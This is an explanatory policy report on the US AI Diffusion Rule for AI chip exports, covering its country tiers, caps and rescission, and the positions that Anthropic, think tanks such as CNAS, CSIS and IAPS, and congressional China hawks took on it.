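# Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule: Anthropic, think tanks and China hawks

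## What the rule would have controlled and what became of it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, to most of the world. Its official name was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, with "diffusion" meaning the spread of chips and models from the United States to other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration never enforced it, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

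Export controls of this sort require the seller to apply to BIS for a license before shipping. BIS reviews the application under a published policy, which may be to presume approval, presume denial, or judge case by case. The Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips from a list of countries to the whole world.

### Why a list of countries no longer seemed enough

BIS imposed strict licensing on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it added more products and countries to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported. The license requirements applied only to countries BIS named, so a seller could ship to a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil without a license. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),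 a Washington think tank, describes the older approach as a line around China and a few other states.

Chips can cross such a line through diversion, which is when someone passes legally exported chips to a forbidden user or country. The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced chips made by Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, to China. Singapore's government has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

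A Chinese company can also use chips it doesn't possess through remote access, which means renting computing power over a network from a data center in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert. Under the older controls, a seller needed a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian owner could therefore buy the same chips and rent them to that company. Megaspeed also sold computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia.

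Another concern was where the largest data centers would be built. A list of forbidden countries does not stop US companies from building most of their new capacity abroad, in places where the US government has little say over security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists among the agency's aims reducing the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. The preamble to the bureau's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), lists the dangers: military and intelligence uses of AI, help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance.

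Under a worldwide control, every shipment of a covered chip needs a license unless an exception applies, so BIS can count the chips going to each country and cap the number.

### The three tiers and the country cap

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and commentators call tiers. Its operative text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), limits the favored group, Tier 1, to the United States and 18 close allies. Twelve are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies located and headquartered in Tier 1 countries could receive chips without a license after signing a one-time certification about how they would use them.

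Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would have presumed denial of license applications to export chips to Tier 3 or to any company headquartered there, wherever the chips were going.

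Tier 2 covered everyone else, which was most of the world, including India, Brazil, the Gulf states and members of the European Union such as Poland. BIS would presume approval of license applications for a Tier 2 country until the chips licensed since the start of 2025 reached the country cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. After that, it would refuse further applications.

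US rules set limits on chips in TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, performs about 1,978.9 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,831.2. The country cap of 790,000,000 TPP was therefore equivalent to 49,901 H100s. The cap would have allowed fewer of the newer, faster chips.

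A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these agreements as aligning the partner's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts.

A buyer outside Tier 3 could receive small orders without a license, up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents. These orders did not count toward the cap, because BIS would count only licensed chips. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not raise it by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to sign a certification, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100-equivalents. But the limit was annual, so a buyer who used it fully in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have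 acquired about 5,100 H100-equivalents without ever applying for a license. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later asked BIS to lower the no-license limit.

### Larger allowances for approved operators

A Tier 2 country could receive more chips than its country cap allowed. Data center operators that met a long list of security conditions could become "validated end users" with their own allowances, which BIS kept separate from the country caps.

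| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| License-free threshold, per buyer and year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,901 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| National operator, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| National operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
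| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 319,900 |

A "national" operator would have obtained approval for one country at a time, and its allowance there would have risen each quarter until 2027. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) rounds the final figure to 320,000 chips, more than six times the country cap. The cap would therefore have mainly affected buyers who lacked approval and wanted more than the license-free amount, and who would have had to share the country's allowance.

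"Universal" operators had to have their headquarters in Tier 1. Once approved they could build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, with advance notice to BIS of each new site. In exchange they accepted limits on where their AI computing power could stand:

- A US company had to keep at least 50 percent of it in the United States.
- Any universal operator, American or not, had to keep at least 75 percent in Tier 1 countries, the United States included.
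- It could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1.

A US company with universal status and a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 500,000 of them abroad, but no more than 250,000 in Tier 2 countries and no more than 70,000 in a single Tier 2 country such as the United Arab Emirates. The rule made these limits conditions of universal status, though summaries often present them as limits on US companies in general. A US cloud company without that status would have needed licenses for its Tier 2 data centers, and its chips there would have counted against each country's cap.

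To satisfy the security conditions, operators had to meet the US government's standard for highly sensitive unclassified data, vet their staff, report their chips by facility twice a year, and drop advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 suppliers. National operators also had to provide customer lists and show they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers.

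### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without buying the chips that trained it. BIS had never controlled weights before. The rule required a license to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country, with a presumption that BIS would deny licenses for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could hold such weights in most of the world if the facility met security requirements.

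The control applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and only above a set amount of training computation. That threshold could rise when someone published an open model, because the control excluded any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the open one. Developers could still lawfully publish a model's weights.

The rule also left foreigners largely free to use AI models over the internet. Approved operators needed BIS's permission to rent out chips to companies from outside Tier 1 for training a controlled model, but not to sell access to finished models or rent out chips for running them.

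### From publication to non-enforcement

The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on January 15, 2025, with an effective date of January 13. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, and the strictest security requirements for data centers would have applied from January 2026.

Anthropic supported the rule and asked for changes to tighten it. Several think tanks and China hawks in Congress, members who favor a hard line against the Chinese government, endorsed the rule or its aims. Some of them did so in letters to the administration. Nvidia, the cloud company Oracle and other technology firms opposed the rule, as did the European Commission and governments of Tier 2 countries.

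On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would issue a replacement "in the future" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). In January 2026, BIS loosened one of the older controls when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule reached internal government review, but the administration withdrew it in March 2026.

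The Diffusion Rule was still law all this time. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on May 12, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, considered whether the May 2025 press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That statute requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Commerce Department argued that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO found that the plan to rescind was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps, but that the order not to enforce was final. The order applied to everyone and suspended their licensing and reporting duties, so GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

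The decision did not revive the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), BIS reminded exporters in the same month that the older controls still applied, including the license requirement for chips going to companies headquartered in China.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect when it was published three days later. An interim final rule is binding immediately, but the public can still comment on it, in this case until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Megaspeed affair was then at its height. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen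 Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

The new rule ended the worldwide license requirement for chips, along with the country caps. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule also removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights. Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived. One is an exception that lets private companies receive chips for development, manufacturing and storage without a license, so long as the chips are ultimately for customers outside Tier 3. The other applies US rules worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, the US would have little control over chips that factories in Taiwan make and ship directly to a third country.

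BIS dropped the worldwide requirement and went back to a list of countries. Licenses are again required for the countries that the controls covered before 2025, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes these five as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says are monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

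The larger novelty concerns remote access. A seller now needs a license for chips bound for a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another Tier 3 country. In the units used above, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831.2 ≈ 758,

or about 760 H100-equivalents. As Morrison Foerster point out, the count runs across data centers that operate as a linked whole, so an operator cannot escape it by splitting the chips between sites. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

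The new rule therefore covers much less of the world than the Diffusion Rule but is stricter about Chinese customers. A Polish company can again import as many chips as it can pay for, but it needs a license to rent more than about 760 H100-equivalents to a Chinese firm, even just to run finished models. Data centers that were already renting out chips this way when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

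## Anthropic's argument for keeping the rule and lowering its license-free threshold

Anthropic set out its case in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on April 29, about two weeks before companies had to comply with the rule. It asked the Trump administration to keep the Diffusion Rule, start it on time and tighten it. The argument rests on six claims:

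1. AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage.
2. Computing power largely determines who can build it.
3. China cannot make enough good chips and depends on American ones.
4. American chips reach China through third countries.
5. Without export limits, new data centers will go up abroad instead of in the United States.
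6. Any delay would give Chinese firms time to stockpile.

The claims about third countries, data centers abroad and stockpiling specifically support a worldwide rule. The other claims would equally support the older controls on China and a list of other countries.

### Why the date matters

Chip controls tend to weaken over time because the target country learns to make its own chips. A three-year shortage matters much more if the decisive technology arrives in two years than if it arrives in fifteen.

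Anthropic gave some evidence that models were improving quickly. For instance, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps toward a biological weapon, though it still made critical errors. But Anthropic offered no argument for the claim that the first country to build powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage, and it later moved away from that view. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) expects powerful AI to have arrived by 2028 and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If there is no finish line, the United States has to keep its lead in chips for many years, and China's progress in making its own chips matters more than it did in Anthropic's 2025 argument.

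### How far computing power decides

The claim about computing power rests on scaling laws, which hold that AI models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Anthropic also used figures from the research group Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American labs had multiplied their training compute by about five each year and Chinese labs by about three. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by a factor of 5/3 a year, or about 4.6 in three years.

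Anthropic read the Chinese slowdown as a sign that export controls work, but it began in late 2021, before BIS imposed its strict chip controls in October 2022. Earlier US restrictions may account for part of the slowdown.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, named the embargo on high-end chips as the main constraint. He said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, or up to four times when "data efficiency gaps" were included. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary from the next day, attributes this whole difference to chip restrictions. But inefficient use of data is partly a matter of method, and a lab might fix it without new chips.

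Chinese labs have since stayed closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly published weights, approached the performance of the best American models. Anthropic attributes this closeness to Chinese talent, smuggled or rented American chips, and distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and takes much less computing power than training from scratch. This explanation supports only a narrower version of the claim. Computing power may decide who reaches a capability first, but a rival with far less of it can follow within months.

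### China's shortage of chips

Anthropic compared how much computing chips by Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, do per watt. Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much as Nvidia's GB200. Computing per watt had risen by 167 percent for Nvidia and 14 percent for Huawei since the companies' 2019 and 2020 chips.

The number of usable chips is a better measure of China's handicap than performance per watt, because China has abundant, cheap energy, as Anthropic itself noted in 2026. In its comment, Anthropic said that 20 percent of Huawei's leading chips came out free of defects, a share that had not improved between 2020 and 2025. In 2026 it cited an analysis of company roadmaps that forecast Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent in 2027. These forecasts cover one Chinese chipmaker, but the gap is so wide that even a large error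 would leave a shortage.

Opponents reply that the controls pushed China to build its own chips. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* makes this argument and adds that Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington approved them. Brussels Report notes that Chinese authorities asked public computing hubs to buy more than half their chips from domestic makers. Anthropic answers that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the controls. Both sides may be right. The controls probably strengthened Beijing's motive, and Chinese chipmakers in 2026 were still far from being able to replace Nvidia.

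### Smuggling and the "tall tales" dispute

Nvidia disputed Anthropic's evidence of smuggling. Anthropic had written that smugglers hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Nvidia's reply that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way.

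Anthropic's footnotes cite news articles for both incidents, but the baby bump contained no AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman coming from Macau with nine iPhones and 202 Intel processors made for ordinary computers.

Anthropic's comment also described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. The average price gives the problem away:

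$12,000,000 ÷ 53,000 ≈ $226.

Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s implies about $23,500 per chip, roughly a hundred times the average price of the chips in the Korean case. Mezha.Media reported that the Korean chips converted analog signals into digital ones, and The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* described them as communication semiconductors. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) gave a larger total of 96,000 chips worth 13.9 billion won, about $10.4 million, which implies an even lower average price. The smuggling began in August 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, the article Anthropic cited. That was two years before the US controls on AI chips. South Korea was also in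 Tier 1, so the Diffusion Rule would not have capped its imports.

Other evidence is much stronger. The comment itself mentioned a case in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips. American prosecutors have since brought cases of their own:

- In the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, prosecutors allege that a company called Hao Global falsified shipping papers to send advanced GPUs to China and elsewhere, with more than $50 million in transfers from China to fund the scheme. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in October 2025.
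- Prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, as Anthropic pointed out in 2026.

The Supermicro case has so far produced only charges, but both cases involve AI chips and substantial sums. Nvidia was right about the baby bump, but if it meant to suggest that AI chip smuggling was a minor problem, it was mistaken.

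The Megaspeed case comes closest to what the Diffusion Rule was meant to control, because the company was based in one Tier 2 country and bought chips in bulk for data centers in another. Under the rule, purchases on that scale would have needed a license or special status. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges or court filings were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

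Much of China's access to American chips abroad came through legal renting rather than smuggling. Anthropic, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. A country cap would have made this harder indirectly, by leaving fewer chips in Malaysia for anyone to rent.

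### Data centers abroad and the risk of delay

Anthropic pointed to other industries to show that data centers might leave the United States. The American share of world semiconductor production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Chinese firms came to dominate solar panels and batteries, which Americans had developed. Anthropic warned that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centers for its AI use.

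There was little sign of this in 2025. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters was in Tier 1 countries. It expected North America's planned capacity through 2027 to be about four times that of Asia-Pacific, and about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. The shortage of chips and grid equipment gave Anthropic a better argument, because while it lasts, a large data center in the Gulf uses supplies that an American one could have had.

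Anthropic showed that Chinese firms stockpile chips when they expect a ban. They had ordered 1.3 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip sold in China, for $16 billion before the administration restricted it. Those sales were legal, but older controls already barred Chinese firms from buying the most advanced chips, so a delay to the Diffusion Rule could help them only through third countries. Anthropic wrote that "aggressive stockpiling" ahead of the May deadline was already under way, but gave no source.

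### The three proposals

Anthropic asked for three changes. It had proposed all three to the White House in March 2025, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*.

**More chips for countries that sign agreements.** The rule already let a Tier 2 government double its country's cap through an agreement with Washington. Anthropic suggested also letting countries with secure data centers and good technology controls move up a tier, which would have loosened the rule for them. But before countries with a high risk of smuggling could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, Anthropic wanted them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

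**A lower license-free threshold.** Because license-free orders did not count toward the country cap of 49,901 H100-equivalents, thirty buyers in one Tier 2 country, each staying just under the threshold at 1,699, could obtain

30 × 1,699 = 50,970

H100-equivalents in a single year, more than the whole cap for three years.

Anthropic warned of "multiple purchases just under this limit". A single company could not lawfully do this, because the limit applied to a full year and to the ultimate parent company. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, also ruled out sales through distributors and required buyers to notify the government when they reached their limit. Sellers had to notify BIS too, so thirty such orders would have left a record. Smugglers would have needed about $1.2 billion at Anthropic's prices, and shell companies that hid their common owner. The Supermicro charges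 suggest that smugglers could raise that much. Notifying BIS is also a weaker check than obtaining a license, because BIS does not have to approve the buyer.

The rule set the threshold in computing power, so it would also have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. By CSIS' figures, 1,700 H100s are equivalent to only about 449 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Ordinary customers would have found the limit tighter each year. Smugglers might not have, since they want computing power rather than a number of chips, and 449 chips are easier to hide than 1,700.

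BIS had chosen a quantity "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". That sensibly limits what one buyer could do with the chips, but it does not address how many chips a large number of buyers could pass on. Anthropic accepted that the exemption served legitimate business. It proposed no new figure and left the choice to the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that decides which foreign companies go on a US blacklist and which data centers receive validated status. The proposal is hard to judge without a number. If the threshold were 200 H100-equivalents, it would take 250 buyers instead of 30 to exceed the cap, but many more ordinary customers would have to apply for licenses.

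Anthropic wanted a larger budget for BIS but again gave no figure. This proposal did not depend on the Diffusion Rule, and the later prosecutions, all under other controls, are good evidence for it. But money is not the only constraint on enforcement. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to Tang, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

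### What the two companies stood to gain

Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Nolan reported. Anthropic did stand to gain from the controls, which leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. They could also leave more chips for American buyers, and Anthropic complained in its comment that short supply was holding American labs back. Anthropic replied to Nvidia that national security is "bigger than the interest of any single company".

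Nvidia's interest was at least as direct, since the rule would have limited its sales in most countries. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would force the company to "retreat from the rest of the world" and leave those markets to Huawei. He overstated the effect, because the rule left sales to Tier 1 countries largely open and gave every Tier 2 country an allowance. Since both companies had a large financial stake, the records of prosecutors and customs agencies are better evidence than either company's account.

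### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic continued to oppose chip sales to China after the administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. In January 2026, as the government moved to allow sales of the H200, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

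In its May paper, Anthropic called for larger enforcement budgets and for action against smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centers, distillation and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It argued that these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which it said would also help safety efforts. Its recommendations did not include country caps or a worldwide license requirement.

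They did include promoting exports of American AI hardware and models, so that Chinese suppliers would not establish themselves abroad. This is close to what Huang had told Congress a year earlier, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 warning that there was not enough equipment to build both at home and overseas. But Anthropic drew a different conclusion about China, arguing that it can export its own chips only if it meets demand at home with American ones, so cutting off that supply would also weaken Huawei in other markets.

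In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei repeated that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, and should crack down on smuggling and "workarounds". Critics had accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that one would shield American companies from competition without addressing the main danger, an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. The rule BIS issued in November restricts what foreign data centers can rent to Chinese companies, which was one of Anthropic's requests.

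## What think tanks and China hawks in Congress endorsed, and on what conditions

Anthropic's apparent allies in Washington mostly asked for less than it did. "Support" for the rule could mean backing it as BIS wrote it, backing its aims but changing the means, or backing strict controls on China without restricting sales to most other countries. By 2026, several leading China hawks wanted to keep all American chips out of China but also wanted the country caps removed. The think tanks mostly backed the rule's aims and proposed changes to it.

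### What the think tanks wanted to keep

The rule tried to meet two conflicting goals. In January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, explained that US officials wanted other countries to build on American AI technology but also wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the most capable systems.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works mainly on defense, sent BIS its comment on the same day as Anthropic. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule's "core national security objectives" but left open whether the administration should continue or modify the rule. Like Anthropic, CNAS's researchers warned that even a short pause would invite stockpiling and smuggling. They also thought the rule's complexity had alarmed foreign partners and urged policymakers to match any revision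 to what the government could enforce.

CNAS's main suggested change was to the caps, which the rule set at the same level for every Tier 2 country, whether or not it had any prospect of rivaling the United States. CNAS recommended keeping "cap-like restrictions" on countries that could overtake the United States in AI, and named the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Few countries have the money and energy to overtake the United States, so a short list is enough to prevent that. But the caps were also meant to keep chips from leaking to China, which can happen through countries that are not close to overtaking the United States, such as Malaysia and Singapore. CNAS's approach therefore needs better enforcement to replace the caps there.

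CNAS also wanted small quantities of chips to stay easy to buy, so that AI applications around the world would run on American technology. This conflicts with Anthropic's request for a lower license-free threshold. On remote access, CNAS preferred to keep the rule's control on model weights. If the administration dropped that control, CNAS wanted licenses to require sellers to accept know-your-customer checks, which identify who is renting very large amounts of computing power. The November 2026 rule also depends on who rents the chips.

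By July 2025 the administration had announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule and had struck deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) called for a move from "global restriction and control" to responsible diffusion with security safeguards. She wanted to keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying other partners with computing power below that level. She supported continued partnerships with the two Gulf states, provided that safeguards kept them from overtaking the United States.

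The concern about the Gulf was the same as in April, but the amounts were much larger. Egan reported that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if all of them were H100s, one year's imports would be ten times the three-year country cap. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so her report doesn't show that the organization changed its mind.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, was more interested in replacing the rule. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, IAPS looks forward to a "strong, streamlined successor" and recommends that importing countries, including allies, either uphold US export controls or face strict import limits. For Tier 1 countries, this could have been tougher than the Diffusion Rule, which let their companies import freely. IAPS also wanted better security for model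 weights stored abroad.

For enforcement, IAPS favored location verification, which lets a seller or regulator check where a chip is without sending an inspector. The Diffusion Rule already required some approved operators to show that their chips had not left the country, and IAPS wanted the technology used more widely. It would help against smuggling but much less against remote access, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it.

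RAND, a research organization, published Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) the day after the administration released the rule. Heim set out to explain the rule to policymakers rather than campaign for it, and in his subtitle he asks whether export controls can create a US-led AI ecosystem. He writes that the rule uses computing power as a "strategic leverage point" to shape how AI spreads. Egan explained that computing power suits that role because, unlike algorithms and know-how, it is physical and depends on a narrow supply chain.

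### Whether Tier 2 countries would drift away

Gregory Allen, who directs the AI center at CSIS, discussed the rule on the day of its release in the CSIS podcast *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). He described it as a "break glass in case of emergency" tool, which the Biden administration used because it believed transformative AI was only a few years away. Allen thought many Tier 2 governments would welcome American chips in return for cutting their AI ties with China. He said UAE diplomats had told him they would accept such terms.

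Allen approved of the rule conditionally. He called its measures "pretty extreme" and said it would be a disaster without immediate reform of energy permits, because the companies it pushed to build in the United States would need power there.

In a February CSIS paper, Harithas (2025) accepted much of the rule's logic but warned of "strategic drift". He first described how the rule could succeed. A Malaysian company might borrow to build a data center for the newest Nvidia chips. If it had to wait for approval, its racks would stand empty while loan payments came due. An American cloud company with universal status could fill them at once, so the Malaysian company would lease it the building. The American company's customers would then build on American software and find it expensive to leave.

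The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, also credited the approved-operator scheme with keeping American and allied firms the "partner of choice" for building data centers. But it warned that the American advantage would not last forever, given China's drive to make its own chips.

Harithas thought the same pressure would breed resentment. Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and India planned about 3,000 megawatts. Governments with such plans would comply at first and use up their allowances, but some would begin to invest in alternatives once they saw that their access depended on Washington's goodwill. They wouldn't need to match Nvidia, because specialized chips for a few industrial uses, perhaps based on the open RISC-V architecture, could give them enough independence, especially when combined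 with openly published Chinese models. Harithas called this a "Third Way" between the United States and China.

The fixed caps could add to the grievance. By the CSIS paper's estimate, the country cap would cover only about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation. Those chips would do as much computing as the original 50,000 H100s, so what a country loses is its position relative to others, whose computing power keeps growing. In absolute terms it would even gain, since Egan reported that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. Over three years that comes to

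2^(36/8) ≈ 23,

so by the end a capped country could train models that would have needed 23 times as much computing power at the start.

Supporters of the rule had a good answer to a simpler version of the drift objection, which is that buyers who cannot get American chips will turn to Huawei. Allen replied that Huawei could not supply them. Most of its AI chips had come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through shell companies, and that route had closed. China's best manufacturer could process only about 20,000 silicon wafers a month at the required level, and Huawei also needed them for phones and laptops. Tier 2 countries therefore had a choice between American chips and "no AI chips". Allen also thought Nvidia would not lose sales, because demand for its chips exceeded supply.

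Harithas agreed about the short term. He cited a projection that China would produce 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million much more powerful processors in the United States alone. The 2026 forecasts that Anthropic cited, which put Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's, suggest Allen was right about this.

But Allen's reply doesn't address the slower drift that worried Harithas most. Harithas conceded that the United States might accept alienating Tier 2 countries if it expected human-level AI within two or three years. If the competition lasts for decades, though, those countries have time to build alternatives. The rule never took effect, so there is no direct evidence either way. Egan found that even close allies were calling for computing power from non-American suppliers, but she connected this with Washington's growing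 use of economic pressure in general.

Harithas proposed keeping the rule but adding a "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get higher caps and faster approvals, and BIS could review the limits every year. He also expected the Trump administration to embrace and expand the rule.

### The letters from Congress

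The strongest early support in Congress came from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, urged the Commerce Secretary to go ahead with the rule in a letter the committee published on January 2, 2025 (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The two men wanted a "global answer" because Chinese companies were getting around export controls through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services. They were less committed to the details, and wrote that "reasonable minds can differ" about the draft's complexity.

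They also wanted "clear redlines" that the published rule did not contain:

- No advanced American chips for any country that houses a Chinese military base or regularly hosts Chinese forces or intelligence capabilities.
- Limits on access to the weights of advanced closed models for any country that hosts Huawei's cloud infrastructure.

BIS instead defined Tier 3 mainly by US arms embargoes. Djibouti, where China has had a naval base since 2017, was therefore in Tier 2 and could have imported chips up to the cap. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi saw the demand for American chips as an opportunity to "pry" countries and companies away from Beijing, with the red lines as conditions for buying them.

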